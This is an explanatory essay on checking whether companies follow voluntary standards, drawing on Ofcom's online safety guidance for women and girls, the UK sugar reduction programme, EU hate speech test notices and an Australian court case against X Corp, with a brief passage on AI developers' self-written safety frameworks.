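# Checking whether companies follow voluntary standards: outcome data, public reports and AI safety frameworks

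## Voluntary standards and the ways to monitor them

A voluntary standard is guidance, a code or a pledge that sets out what a company should do but carries no penalty of its own for ignoring it. The company it addresses is called the provider, a term used in UK law for the legal entity behind a website or app. Since nobody can fine a provider merely for ignoring a voluntary standard, people need other ways to check whether providers follow it. They can ask providers what they have done, inspect the products, measure whether the harm in question has fallen, and publish what they learn. The same problem arises with the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves.

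On 25 November 2025 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, published guidance called "A safer life online for women and girls". It recommends dozens of measures that social media firms, dating apps, games, pornography sites and search engines are free to decline. Ofcom is preparing an assessment of how they responded, which it plans to publish in 2027. Until then, this example shows how a regulator approaches monitoring, but not how well the monitoring works.

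### Why Ofcom issues guidance it cannot enforce

The Online Safety Act 2023 makes providers legally responsible for protecting people in the UK from illegal content and children from harmful content. A provider that breaks those duties risks a fine of up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, or having its service blocked in the UK, according to Nation.Cymru's *Ofcom to report social media firms that fail to protect women*. Section 54 of the Act, *OFCOM's guidance about protecting women and girls*, requires Ofcom to publish guidance on content and activity that disproportionately affects women and girls, but does not oblige providers to follow it. Ofcom must first consult the Domestic Abuse Commissioner and the Commissioner for Victims and Witnesses. SCL's *Ofcom issues final guidance on protecting women and girls online* (2025) describes the guidance as a voluntary code without statutory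 force, which is right about its effect on companies, although the Act required Ofcom to produce it.

Part of the explanation is political. According to the End Violence Against Women Coalition's *New Ofcom VAWG guidance is welcome* (2025), the original bill did not mention women or girls, and the coalition campaigned with the charity Glitch to change that. The campaigners got guidance, but in Glitch's *Protecting Women and Girls' Online*, the charity's executive director says she would prefer at least a statutory code of practice.

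A single binding rule would also be hard to write. In its consultation on the draft guidance, *A safer life online for women and girls* (2025), Ofcom pointed out that misogynistic speech is often legal, even though at scale it can normalise harmful beliefs. Anonymity protects both abusers and the women hiding from them. Services differ a great deal, and perpetrators pick up new tools quickly. With guidance, a regulator can collect measures that some firms already use and urge others to try them.

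Guidance can also be an interim step before law. Hash matching is the clearest example. The technique reduces a known image to a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, and checks new uploads against a list of hashes, so that a service can stop people from reposting an intimate image shared without consent. In February 2025 Ofcom included hash matching among its voluntary steps "for now", while it prepared to consult on a firmer measure. Ofcom (2026) reports that by 9 September 2026 it had added hash matching to its Codes of Practice, with effect from 30 September, and had opened an enforcement programme on how services are adopting it.

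### Foundational steps and good practice steps

The guidance covers four kinds of harm: misogynistic abuse and sexual violence; pile-ons and coordinated harassment; stalking and coercive control; and image-based sexual abuse. Ofcom (2025) set out nine areas of action for these harms, grouped under taking responsibility, preventing harm and supporting users. The examples below come from the February 2025 draft.

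| Group | Action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Taking responsibility | 1. Govern the service with these harms in mind | Consult subject experts when setting policy |
| | 2. Assess the risks to women and girls | Survey users and talk to survivors |
| | 3. Be transparent | Publish how common the harms are and how well safety measures work |
| Preventing harm | 4. Test products for ways to abuse them | Have testers play the part of a malicious user |
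| | 5. Set safer defaults | Bundle privacy settings so that a user can lock an account quickly |
| | 6. Reduce the circulation of harmful material | Use hash matching for intimate images |
| Supporting users | 7. Give users more control | Let a user block many accounts at once |
| | 8. Make reporting workable | Design reporting for people living with domestic abuse |
| | 9. Act when harm occurs | Penalise users who break the rules repeatedly |

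Ofcom divides the steps within each action into two layers, which Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom issues final guidance on protecting women and girls online* (2025) describes as a baseline of safety and additional steps that build on it. The baseline consists of foundational steps, which Ofcom took from its Codes and risk assessment guidance. Ofcom's *Guidance at a glance*, a summary table issued with the draft, matches each of these to a legal duty in the Act. The additional layer consists of good practice steps, more than 60 by Ofcom's count, which go beyond what the law requires. In Action 6, for example, removing illegal content swiftly once the provider knows about it is a foundational step. Prompting a user to reconsider an abusive message before posting it and cutting off advertising income from misogynistic videos are good practice steps.

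The boundary between the Codes and good practice is not sharp. A measure in the Codes is one recognised way to meet a duty, but Ofcom accepts "other effective measures" in its place. Good practice cannot replace the foundational steps, but a provider can cite it as part of its case that it meets its duties overall. This gives a company's lawyers a modest reason, apart from publicity, to take voluntary good practice seriously.

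The movement of steps from voluntary guidance into the Codes matters more for monitoring. Hash matching was voluntary when the guidance came out and became a Codes measure ten months later. If Ofcom finds in 2027 that more services match hashes, it will not be able to credit the whole increase to voluntary guidance, because an enforceable duty will have backed the measure since September 2026, and firms probably began responding earlier, once they saw the change coming.

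### What a regulator can do without enforcement powers

On the day Ofcom published the guidance, its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, wrote to the chairs of three parliamentary committees. In the letter, *A safer life online for women and girls* (Dawes, 2025), she promised to monitor how providers apply the guidance and to use enforcement powers "where legal duties are not met". For the voluntary parts of the guidance, Ofcom has to rely on softer tools than enforcement.

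Ofcom can gather information from providers about their own conduct, which is called self-reporting. The Act will make a form of self-reporting compulsory for the largest services. Ofcom's *Our consultation on transparency notices to improve online safety* describes annual transparency reports in which providers must answer questions that Ofcom sets, followed by a yearly report from Ofcom comparing services. Ofcom expects to send the final notices in 2027, which is probably too late for the answers to inform its assessment of the guidance. Ofcom can also get information from outsiders. It has signed an information-sharing agreement with StopNCII.org, which runs the leading third-party database of hashes for intimate images and can see which services use it.

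Ofcom can supervise firms, which in practice means writing to them, meeting them and asking again. It sent an open letter to providers on launch day and promised meetings and an industry roundtable in 2026. By September 2026 it was concentrating on a range of services chosen for their reach among UK users and the risks they pose to women and girls. The update does not name these services.

Ofcom can issue a public report, which is a published account of providers' conduct. Outside bodies and providers themselves can also write such reports. In the consultation, Ofcom said it wanted to highlight providers taking "meaningful and bold action" and to spotlight those that are not, so that women and girls could make informed choices about the services they use. Hersey (2025), in *Platforms face shaming threat as UK online safety watchdog's latest gambit*, interpreted the plan as a threat of public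 shaming. The plan relies heavily on the assumption that naming companies changes what they do, which is an empirical question.

Finally, Ofcom can recommend changes to the law. According to its *Tech firms must up their game to tackle online harms* (2025), it will consider making formal recommendations to government on strengthening the Act if providers' action falls short. There is a recent precedent in child safety, where the Act requires Ofcom to review the categories of harmful content. Ofcom published its first such review, *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), in October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom Issues First Statutory Report On Child Safety* (2026) explains that Ofcom advised moving content that stigmatises body types or glorifies depression into a stricter category. Providers would then have to look for such content, whereas they currently have to assess its risk only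 if they have already identified it on their service. A recommendation isn't binding until ministers and Parliament act on it, but it gives companies a reason to make changes before the law requires them.

### The assessment planned for 2027

Ofcom has given several dates for the assessment. Its February 2025 consultation put it in the first half of 2027, about 18 months after the final guidance. On launch day, the press release and the letter to the committees said summer 2027, while Dawes (2025) told providers May 2027 in the open letter *A safer life online for women and girls*. When Ofcom opened a call for evidence on 9 September 2026, its update that day said "next summer" and the page for the call, *A safer life online for women and girls report*, said the second quarter of 2027, which are both consistent with June.

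On 9 March 2026 the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, met Snapchat, Meta, YouTube, TikTok and other companies and encouraged Ofcom to report as soon as possible on which of them were failing to act, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tech companies must go 'above and beyond' to protect women and girls*. The department's release describes platforms as "failing to comply", which is imprecise because no provider has to take these steps. Six months later Ofcom still planned to report in mid-2027.

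The assessment has three strands. The first is uptake, meaning what each provider has done, or declined to do, since November 2025. According to the launch documents, this will cover individual providers as well as the industry as a whole. The second is evidence from experts and civil society, which Ofcom sought through the call, with a deadline of 4 November 2026. The third is what women and girls say has changed. According to the page for the call, this will be only "a snapshot", based on the information available at the time.

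Ofcom's response form, *A Safer Life Online for Women and Girls* (2026), contains more searching questions than the press release suggests. Ofcom asks which good practice steps services have implemented and which alternatives they have chosen. It wants evidence that the steps reduced harm and evidence that they had limited impact. It also asks how common and how severe the harms now are, how experiences differ between services, and whether any changes "appear to be associated with" what providers did. That wording is suitably modest, since evidence of this kind can probably support little more than an association. However, Ofcom sets no metric for any of this and asks mainly for material from November 2025 onwards, so a comparison with the period before the guidance will depend on whatever earlier surveys exist.

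### Uptake, outcomes and the four possible cases

Ofcom's questions mix two kinds of measure. An uptake indicator measures whether a provider has adopted a recommended practice. An outcome indicator measures the result the practice is meant to bring about, such as less harm to users. For example, some practices aim to reduce pile-ons, in which many users attack one woman at once. Whether a service lets its users block or mute many accounts at once is an uptake indicator, and an outsider can check it in an afternoon by opening an account. The share of women on that service who say in a survey that they were the target of a pile-on in the past year is an outcome indicator. Measuring it requires a large sample and asking the same question in at least two rounds of the survey.

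Putting the two together for a single provider gives four cases.

| | Pile-ons became less common | Pile-ons did not become less common |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider adopted mass blocking** | The result Ofcom hopes for. The tool may have worked, or something else may have reduced the harm. | The tool may not work, few users may have found it, or it may have held back a rise. |
| **Provider did not adopt it** | The provider may have used another method, or the harm may have fallen for reasons outside its control. | The result one would expect if the tool matters, and the easiest case in which to press the provider. |

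When uptake and outcome point the same way, a regulator can at least give a plausible explanation, though it may still be wrong. Monitoring is harder when they point in different directions, because each such case has several possible explanations that call for different responses.

Suppose the provider adopted mass blocking and pile-ons did not decline. If the tool does not work, Ofcom should stop recommending it. If the provider made it hard to find, Ofcom should press for a better version. If pile-ons would have doubled without it, the provider deserves credit. To tell which is true, Ofcom would have to estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the outcome without the standard, and neither indicator provides that estimate. Counts of reported abuse can also mislead. Several of the good practice steps make abuse easier to report, and Ofcom expects that users may then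 be more able and willing to report it. Reports could therefore rise at a service that follows this advice even if abuse stays flat or falls.

In the opposite case, where the provider ignored the recommendation and harm fell anyway, the provider may have done nothing wrong. Ofcom does not expect every step to suit every service, so it asks about alternatives. But harm can also fall because the people it targeted have left. In the consultation, Ofcom cites UNESCO research in which one in five of the women journalists surveyed said they had withdrawn from all online interaction after abuse. A service that drives women away will in time record fewer attacks on them. A change in the law can have a similar effect on the figures. Eastern Eye's *Ofcom raises concerns over social media algorithms* reports that the government plans to bar under-16s from the main social media platforms from spring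 2027. If the ban starts on time, girls' experience of those platforms could change just before Ofcom publishes, whether or not the platforms followed the guidance.

In its October 2026 report on children, Ofcom found no significant change in the proportion of children who encountered harmful content during the first nine months after child safety duties took effect in July 2025. Those duties are binding, so a lack of change does not by itself show that a standard is weak because it is voluntary. It also does not show whether providers neglected their duties or took the required measures to little effect. According to Eastern Eye, Ofcom recorded reductions on some services, including YouTube, Pinterest and Facebook, which the overall figure hides. An assessment that names individual providers therefore needs uptake and outcome figures for each service.

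### Standards that AI developers write for themselves

AI developers are also providers in this sense, and the voluntary standard that matters most for them is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Ofcom wrote a single list of steps and can compare every service against it, but each AI developer writes its own framework and chooses what to promise, how precisely to word it and when to revise it. Measuring uptake therefore means checking whether the developer did what its own framework commits it to, such as running the tests it described before releasing a model. Much of the evidence for this is internal to the company, and outsiders can't check it by opening an account. Outcome indicators are also weaker, because safety frameworks mostly concern severe and infrequent events, and even a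 careless developer would get through most years without a catastrophe.

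## Choosing indicators and collecting independent data

Regulators and AI developers tend to write voluntary standards as advice or promises, which nobody can measure as written. Checking compliance requires breaking the text into claims that evidence could disprove, and then finding evidence that the company does not control. Mistakes in choosing the claims are hard to fix because nobody can go back and measure what conditions were before the standard came out.

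### Breaking a recommendation into claims

A useful example is user red teaming, an Ofcom good practice step in which testers attack a service as a malicious user would. *Stronger voices* (Thelwall, 2025), a policy brief from the London School of Economics (LSE), quotes the draft wording, under which a provider "could" also repeat the exercise periodically, even without major developments, because perpetrators adapt quickly. According to Lewis Silkin, the final guidance keeps the action that includes this step. That action covers product testing and "abusability evaluations", which check how easily someone could turn a feature against other users.

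The draft step contains two explicit claims about a provider, that it has done red teaming and that it keeps doing it. It also implies that the provider fixes the problems its testers find, although it does not mention repairs, and that women and girls come to less harm as a result. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. If Ofcom only asks companies whether they do red teaming, many could say yes and reveal very little.

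Each claim needs an indicator (the thing to count) and a denominator (the total to count it against). Forty tested features is most of the total for a provider with 45 features, but only a tenth for one with 400. The claim also needs a baseline (the same measurement from before the standard), a target (the level at which the provider has done what the standard recommends) and a measurement date. The table below gives these for the red teaming step. Ofcom has set none of these values, and the targets are only illustrations.

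| Claim | Indicator and denominator | Baseline | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider tests for abuse | Features that a red team attacked, out of all features that let one user contact, find or post about another | Year to November 2025 | 80% | End of 2026 |
| It repeats the tests | Features retested within 12 months, out of all features tested at least a year ago | Year to November 2025 | 90% | End of 2027 |
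| It fixes what it finds | Serious weaknesses fixed within 90 days, out of all serious weaknesses found | Year to November 2025 | 90% | End of 2026 |
| Women come to less harm | Women who report unwanted contact in the past year, out of all women who used the service in that year, including those who have left | A survey from before November 2025, if one exists | One fifth lower | Spring 2027 |

Filling in the table reveals problems that are easy to miss in the prose. "Periodically" has no interval, so whoever does the checking has to choose one, and a provider can fairly complain if it learns of the choice only afterwards. The percentage in the third row can also be higher for a team that looks less hard for weaknesses. A team that finds two serious weaknesses and fixes both scores 100%, while a team that finds 200 and fixes 150 scores 75%, even though the second team has probably done more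 for users. Publishing the number of weaknesses and the hours of testing next to the percentage would let readers see this difference. A provider might be able to reconstruct the baseline for the first three rows from its own records, but not for the fourth, because women surveyed in 2027 will not reliably remember 2025.

### Criticism of Ofcom's approach

Thelwall's main complaint is that Ofcom proposed vague reporting and assessment measures without useful guidance "on what harms to measure". This is a little harsh if taken literally, since a chapter of Ofcom's draft covers four areas of harm, and Thelwall acknowledges that the research behind it is thorough. Her point is that Ofcom never specified what to measure in each area. Providers are to monitor and manage risks, but each provider decides which risks to include and what level is too high. She wants Ofcom to set risk metrics for every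 area of harm so that outsiders can track results across services. She also recommends moving abusability testing from good practice into the foundational steps.

Thelwall was writing about the draft, but the criticism still seems fair because Ofcom's 2026 call for evidence also included no metrics. If each service measures harm in its own way, Ofcom may receive a lot of data in 2027 but be unable to compare services.

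In its response to the same draft, Meta said that Ofcom and the public may scrutinise "every measure not implemented by a service", and that the public could see a missing measure as a failure even where it is irrelevant to the service. It therefore asked Ofcom to assess whether each voluntary step was relevant, and cautioned against judging a platform solely on whether it had adopted particular steps. Meta also asked whether Ofcom would grade services, whether the grade would be an overall average or separate for each of the nine actions, how Ofcom would compare encrypted services with others, and whether companies could see the criteria and the assessment before publication.

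Meta has an interest in a lenient assessment, but its objection about gaps has some force. If Ofcom counted adopted steps out of its full list, a service with no private messages would lose marks for lacking protections in private messages. Ofcom could solve this by counting only the steps that apply to a service and recording alternatives separately. It would have to write the rules on which steps apply before it collects answers, since otherwise a company could raise its score by declaring the steps it hasn't adopted irrelevant. Thelwall and Meta want very different guidance, but both would benefit if Ofcom published its criteria early.

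In the draft, Ofcom encouraged services to publish data on reports of abuse broken down by gender, where they already hold it. Meta replied that its reviewers typically see only the post in question and may not know the gender of the person who wrote or reported it, a problem that better criteria won't solve. It also asked Ofcom to prioritise existing data over data that companies would have to create. There are real privacy reasons for not recording everyone's gender, but without that information a company's own records may not show how much abuse women receive on its service, and someone will have to ask women directly.

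### Averages and totals in the sugar reduction programme

In 2016 the British government launched a programme with much better data. It challenged the food industry to cut sugar by 20% by 2020 in the foods that contribute most to children's sugar intake, such as biscuits, breakfast cereals, chocolate and yogurt. The target was voluntary, but it had a deadline, an indicator (sugar per 100 g) and a baseline year (2015). The final results for food, published in the UK government's *Sugar reduction* (2022), show a 3.5% reduction in products sold by retailers and manufacturers, far short of the target.

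The headline indicator was the sales-weighted average, which gives popular products more influence than obscure ones. To calculate it, multiply each product's sugar content by the amount sold, add up the results and divide by total sales:

average = (s₁ × q₁ + s₂ × q₂ + …) ÷ (q₁ + q₂ + …)

Here, s is grams of sugar per 100 g of a product and q is the number of tonnes sold. The weighting makes sense because halving the sugar in a bestselling cereal matters more than halving it in one that few people buy. But it also means the average can change when no manufacturer has changed a recipe. Suppose a company sells two products, and sales of the less sugary one double.

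| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of product A (10 g of sugar per 100 g) | 100 t | 200 t |
| Sales of product B (20 g of sugar per 100 g) | 100 t | 100 t |
| Sales-weighted average | 15.0 g | 13.3 g |
| Simple average of the two recipes | 15.0 g | 15.0 g |
| Total sugar sold | 30 t | 40 t |

The sales-weighted average falls by 11% while total sugar sold rises by 33%. Both figures are correct, but a company would prefer to publicise the first.

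Something similar happened with sweet spreads. Their sales-weighted average sugar content fell by 10.1%, one of the best results in the programme. The UK government attributes this largely to rising sales of peanut butter, which contains less sugar than most other spreads. The total amount of sugar sold in the category rose by 24.5%.

The programme allowed this, as it gave companies three ways to make progress: changing recipes, shrinking portions and steering customers towards products with less sugar. Whether the peanut butter effect counts as success depends on the claim being tested. To find out whether manufacturers changed their recipes, an analyst could apply the 2015 sales figures to the recipes of both years. In the example above, this gives 15 g both times, correctly showing that the recipes didn't change, although the method can't handle products that were introduced or discontinued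 in between. For a claim about how much sugar people buy, the total is more relevant.

Total sugar sold in the programme's food categories rose by 7.1% between 2015 and 2020, and the total volume of food sold rose by 8.1%. The final year included the first six months of the pandemic, when people stockpiled food and ate at home because restaurants and schools had closed. Some of the increase therefore reflects the shift to eating at home, but the government could not determine how much. It kept the full 52 weeks of data because leaving out the lockdown months would have made the final year hard to compare with earlier ones.

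These totals don't fit the headline well. If sugar rose by 7.1% and volume by 8.1%, the average sugar content of everything sold fell by only about 0.9%. Part of the gap probably arises because the headline gives little weight to shifts between categories, such as the 27.8% growth in chocolate sales while yogurt sales fell. The figures may also cover different products, since dividing total sugar by total volume doesn't reproduce the published result for sweet spreads either. Anyone who publishes an average should also publish the total and explain how the two relate.

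The government did not have to take the industry's word for any of this. It bought sales and nutrition data from the consumer panel of Kantar, a market research firm. Independent data still had several weaknesses:

- The 2015 data on cakes and on "morning goods" such as pastries was too thin to use, so the government measured those two categories from 2017. Even then, the 2020 data covered about 30% more cake products and 50% more morning goods than the 2017 data.
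- For 426 products, analysts carried nutrition figures over from the previous year, which could hide recent changes.
- The estimates have no confidence intervals, so nobody can tell which of the small changes are due to chance.
- For cafes and restaurants, the government could not match sales to nutrition data for each product. It had to use a simple average, which fell by 0.2% between 2017 and 2020.

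Kantar's terms also required the government to get written agreement from each retailer or manufacturer before publishing that company's results. Of the 106 businesses it contacted, 58 agreed, 5 refused and 43 did not reply. A company could therefore keep its results out of the public report by refusing or not replying, and nearly half did. The published results are probably not typical of the whole group, since companies with good results had more reason to agree. The government needed no permission for restaurants and cafes, because the nutrition data came from their websites.

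A regulator should negotiate the right to publish when it buys the data, and it can also look for another supplier. *The sugar content of foods in the UK by category and company*, which covers 2015 to 2018, used sales estimates from a different firm, Euromonitor, to calculate the sales-weighted average and total sugar for 353 brands from 99 companies.

### Test notices under the EU hate speech code

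The European Commission arranged for people to report hate speech to social media companies because no market research firm sells figures on how the companies treat such reports. In May 2016, Facebook, Twitter, Microsoft and YouTube signed a voluntary code of conduct with the Commission. They promised to review most reports of hate speech within 24 hours and to remove the content if it was illegal. Other platforms, including Instagram and TikTok, joined later.

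*The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (Michalon, 2025) describes how the monitoring worked. For about six weeks in each round, organisations with experience of hate speech looked for posts they considered illegal and reported them through the tools available to any user. If the company ignored a report, the organisation could send it again through a channel reserved for "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports a platform treats as more reliable. The organisations recorded what happened and sent the results to the Commission. Their number grew from 12 in the first round to 36 in the seventh.

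The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) covers the seventh and last round under the original code. Between 28 March and 13 May 2022 the organisations sent 3,634 notices, 2,765 of them as ordinary users and 869 as trusted flaggers. The Commission's main scores for each company were the percentage of reported items that the company removed and the percentage of notices that it assessed within 24 hours. The table gives the removal rates for the three large platforms that took part throughout. Its dates are publication dates, which could be months after the test.

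| Round | Facebook | YouTube | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 28.3% | 48.5% | 19.1% |
| May 2017 | 66.5% | 66.0% | 37.4% |
| January 2018 | 79.8% | 75.0% | 45.7% |
| February 2019 | 82.4% | 85.4% | 43.5% |
| June 2020 | 87.6% | 79.7% | 35.9% |
| October 2021 | 70.2% | 58.8% | 49.8% |
| November 2022 | 69.1% | 90.4% | 45.4% |

All three companies removed much more in the second round than in the first. The average removal rate across all the companies later fell from 71% in 2020 to 62.5% in 2021, and was 63.6% in 2022. The share of notices assessed within 24 hours fell faster, from 90.4% to 81% and then 64.4%. Yet the Commission could still report in 2022 that every company was on target, because the code required only a majority. If companies pass a target easily in the early rounds, their performance can get much worse before they miss it.

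The removal rate is a weaker indicator than it appears, because companies that signed the code never promised to remove every reported post. The rate should be measured against the number of illegal posts, but in these tests the reporting organisations decided which posts were illegal. Facebook disagreed with them in 15.5% of its cases in 2022, Instagram in 16.4% and YouTube in 3%. A company that removed 85% of the reported posts might have kept its promise completely, or it might have been too ready to judge illegal posts lawful. Only an independent legal review of the disputed cases could show which.

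The score also depends on the mix of notices, just as the sugar average depends on the mix of products. In 2022 companies removed 69.6% of posts that called for murder or violence, but 59.1% of those that used defamatory words or pictures. The removal rate was 25.4 percentage points higher for notices from trusted flaggers than for notices from ordinary users. Raising the trusted flaggers' share of notices by ten points would therefore raise the overall removal rate by about 2.5 points, even if every company treated each kind of notice as before. Results for separate groups are safer to compare across years than a single average.

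### When companies know about the test

A test works best if the company cannot tell it apart from normal business. Companies in the EU rounds probably could. Michalon reports that the Commission withheld the exact dates but gave companies a broader timeframe, which one official defended as transparency. Several of the organisations believed that platforms could also recognise a test from the unusual pattern of reports. One participant said that in the relevant offices "no one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" during the test.

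A Commission official accepted that companies were probably aware of the monitoring but disputed that it changed how they handled hate speech. To check whether it did, groups of organisations began to run similar tests outside the official periods. One of these, the sCAN project, collected data both in official rounds and in two rounds of its own between 2018 and 2020. With few exceptions, platforms removed a larger share of reported content within 24 hours during the official rounds, sometimes a much larger one. Because the tests took place at different times, other factors may have contributed, including changes to moderators' working conditions in the pandemic. But later "shadow" rounds had similar results, so the official figures probably overstated the companies' usual performance.

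A better design would spread the tests over the year, so that companies couldn't try harder only in the weeks when they were being tested. From January 2023 a larger group of organisations did this through the SafeNet project, which collected between about 1,700 and 7,200 cases per platform. Michalon found that most companies fell well short of their commitments on this measure in 2023 and 2024. However, continuous testing requires more work from groups that are often small, and even the six-week rounds had taken time and staff away from their usual activities.

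Results can also differ widely between countries, which a European average would hide. In tests in five countries in 2020, platforms assessed 98% of the reported content in Estonia and Slovakia but 2% in Romania. The samples were small (48 to 122 cases per country), but a 96-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

### The monitoring exercise since 2025

In January 2025 the Commission brought a revised code into the framework of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Inside Global Tech's *Introduction of the Revised Code of Conduct and the Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that companies now commit to review at least half of the notices from approved "monitoring reporters" within 24 hours, and to make best efforts to review two thirds. Smaller companies can choose whether to sign, while very large platforms that sign are audited every year for adherence.

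The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) describes the new test as "mystery shopping", a retail term for using inspectors who pose as customers. The test lasts at most six weeks, and the first took place in November and December 2025. Only five of the 12 signatories received relevant notices: Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The Commission concluded that these platforms had kept their commitment to review most such notices within 24 hours. It warned that the method has changed too much for the results to be compared with those of earlier rounds, so the series that began in 2016 has effectively ended.

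The organisations that sent the notices published figures that look quite different. The International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH) coordinated the exercise. According to its *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026), YouTube assessed 19.9% of notices from ordinary users within 24 hours, far below half. The other four platforms passed, with 55.0% for X, 72.3% for Facebook, 76.9% for TikTok and 82.2% for Instagram.

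The contradiction probably comes from the indicator. INACH judged whether a platform had assessed a notice by whether the platform responded. It found no sign of an assessment for 74.1% of the notices to YouTube, and the same percentage received no feedback. If YouTube reviewed a notice promptly but did not tell the sender, INACH would have counted it as not reviewed. The 19.9% figure would then measure how often YouTube answers quickly, which matters to users but is a separate commitment. Companies can look up the time of every review in their own systems, but outsiders would have to trust the times they report.

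The two sides also disagree about which notices should count. According to the Commission, every platform in the test except X considered a significant share of the cases disputed or erroneous, and many of the errors seem to have arisen because reporters used the wrong channel. INACH says its members used several channels and complains that these are complex and inconsistent. If experts can easily choose the wrong channel, ordinary users probably do so too. Excluding those cases gives a fair picture of how a company handles correct notices, but it leaves out people who gave up or failed to find the right channel. The Commission and the companies should agree on how to treat such cases before the next round begins, while nobody knows whom the rule will favour.

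### How much a sample can reveal

Test notices are a sample, so the results would vary somewhat even if a company's behaviour stayed the same. For a percentage p from a random sample of n notices, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Suppose a company removes 63 of 100 reported posts. With p = 0.63 and n = 100, the margin of error is about 9.5 percentage points, so the true removal rate could plausibly be between about 53% and 73%. A second company removes 72 of 100. Combining the uncertainty in both samples gives a margin of about 13 points on the difference between the companies, which is larger than the observed difference of 9 points. The second company may be better, or the two may be equally good, so ranking one above the other would rest partly on luck.

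Larger samples help slowly, because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of notices. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 63% and 72%, the organisations would need to send each company roughly 420 notices. In the 2022 round, Facebook received 1,558, Twitter 1,097, YouTube 423, Instagram 398 and TikTok 151.

For those numbers, the formula gives a margin of 2.3 points for Facebook's removal rate and 7.8 points for TikTok's. TikTok removed 60.2% and Instagram 58.4%, a difference far too small to rank them. YouTube removed 90.4% and Twitter 45.4%, a difference large enough to show that they treated these notices differently. The same calculation can test a company against a fixed target. Twitter assessed 54.3% of notices within 24 hours, with a margin of 2.9 points, so it exceeded the 50% target by slightly more than chance would explain.

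All these margins are minimums, because the formula assumes a random sample and the organisations chose posts according to their own languages, interests and staff. The Commission warned that its figures were not statistically representative of illegal hate speech online. If one organisation sends a company 50 similar posts, they may provide little more information than five different ones, and collecting more posts of the same sort doesn't solve the problem. Regulators who intend to name companies should publish the number of cases and the margin with every score, and should put companies into broad groups when the differences are small.

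### Compelling answers about voluntary expectations

Outsiders can test how a platform responds to reported content, but they can't see how many moderators it employs or which detection software it runs. Unusually, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can seek such information by ordering a company to report on how far it has met the Basic Online Safety Expectations. Under these expectations, which the Online Safety Act 2021 provides for, services should take reasonable steps to keep users safe, minimise certain harmful material and run a complaints system. A company faces no civil penalty simply for falling short of the expectations, but it may face one if it fails to answer the regulator as fully as it can.

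According to the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026), the Commissioner sent Twitter a notice on 22 February 2023 with 31 questions about child sexual exploitation material, to be answered by 29 March. Most questions required a yes, a no or a number, followed by an explanation. This format is sensible because a bare number is easy to compare, whereas a company can easily pad a long explanation given on its own. X Corp., into which Twitter merged during this period, replied on the last day but left five questions or parts of questions blank and answered many others incompletely. It supplied the missing details on 5 May, after the Commissioner wrote to point out the gaps.

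The legal argument took another three years. In October 2023 the Commissioner fined X Corp A$610,500, according to Cosoleto's *Elon Musk's X Corp loses court challenge*. X argued that it did not have to answer a notice addressed to Twitter. It lost in October 2024 and again on appeal in July 2025, according to eSafety's *X Corp penalised after failing to fully comply with transparency notice*. On 21 May 2026 the court ordered X to pay an agreed penalty of A$650,000, against a maximum of A$687,500, and A$100,000 towards the Commissioner's costs.

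The judge thought the penalty should be near the maximum so that it would be a real deterrent and more than "a cost of doing business". Such a sum may not deter a company of X's size. Still, the Commissioner had the missing answers within about ten weeks of sending the notice, long before the courts had finished. A voluntary questionnaire would have given her much less leverage to get them.

The case also shows a limit of compelled answers. It is much easier to prove that a company left a question blank than that it answered falsely. At the start of the proceedings, eSafety alleged that X had failed to respond to some questions or had failed to respond "truthfully and accurately". X eventually admitted only that its answers were missing or incomplete, and the court's declaration covers only what X admitted.

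A company also only has to answer as far as it can. That limit is reasonable, but it means a company may avoid an awkward question by never collecting the data. Meta described this gap when it distinguished data that exists from data that does not. A regulator can reduce the problem by announcing its indicators early enough for companies to start recording them.

The court also ordered that X's answers remain confidential, because they describe systems for detecting abuse material and could help offenders evade detection. Officials can still disclose the information in the course of their duties, but outsiders can't inspect the answers in the court file.

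### Choosing a source for each claim

The table compares four ways of getting evidence. "Test purchases" includes any test in which someone poses as an ordinary user, such as the EU notices.

| Source | Cost | Likely bias | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys of users | High, because samples must be large and the survey has to be repeated | Faulty memories, people who decline to take part, and people who have left the service | With difficulty, as long as someone else chooses the respondents and the questions |
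| Test purchases | Moderate for a short test and high for a continuous one; most of the cost is staff time | The testers' choice of cases, countries and channels | Fairly easily, if it knows the dates or can recognise the testers |
| Sales or usage data from a third party | Moderate where a market research firm already collects it; often unavailable otherwise | Gaps in coverage, and changes in what people buy | It can hardly falsify the data, but it may be able to block publication or promote whichever products improve the average |
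| Compelled answers | Low if the company cooperates and very high if it goes to court | The company knows more than the regulator and describes its own conduct | By answering partially, defining terms narrowly or not collecting the data |

No single source in this table can cover all four claims about red teaming. Only the provider knows how many features its testers attacked and how many weaknesses it fixed, so checking the first three claims means compelling the provider to answer, preferably with a request for the underlying test records. Ofcom's transparency notices will not cover most dating apps and small forums. Checking the fourth claim requires a survey of women, partly because of the limits on gender data that Meta described.

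Testers posing as ordinary users could check a provider's answers. If a company claims to have fixed the weaknesses that let banned users return under new names, a tester can try to return that way. Thelwall recommends that Ofcom fund an independent "red team" from civil society to look for vulnerabilities that endanger women and girls. Such a team would see only what a user can see, and would need to vary its accounts and timing so that companies did not learn to recognise it. But if it kept finding serious weaknesses in a service that reported excellent results, Ofcom would know to examine that company's answers first.

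## Inferring compliance from outcomes

Even with good data on harm, Ofcom won't be able to tell whether the guidance made a difference unless it estimates how much harm would have occurred without it. Economists have studied this problem mostly with pollution data, because many American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government every year, whether or not they join a voluntary programme. Even with such data, economists disagree about the effect of a programme that ended in the 1990s.

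### Why good and bad results both mislead

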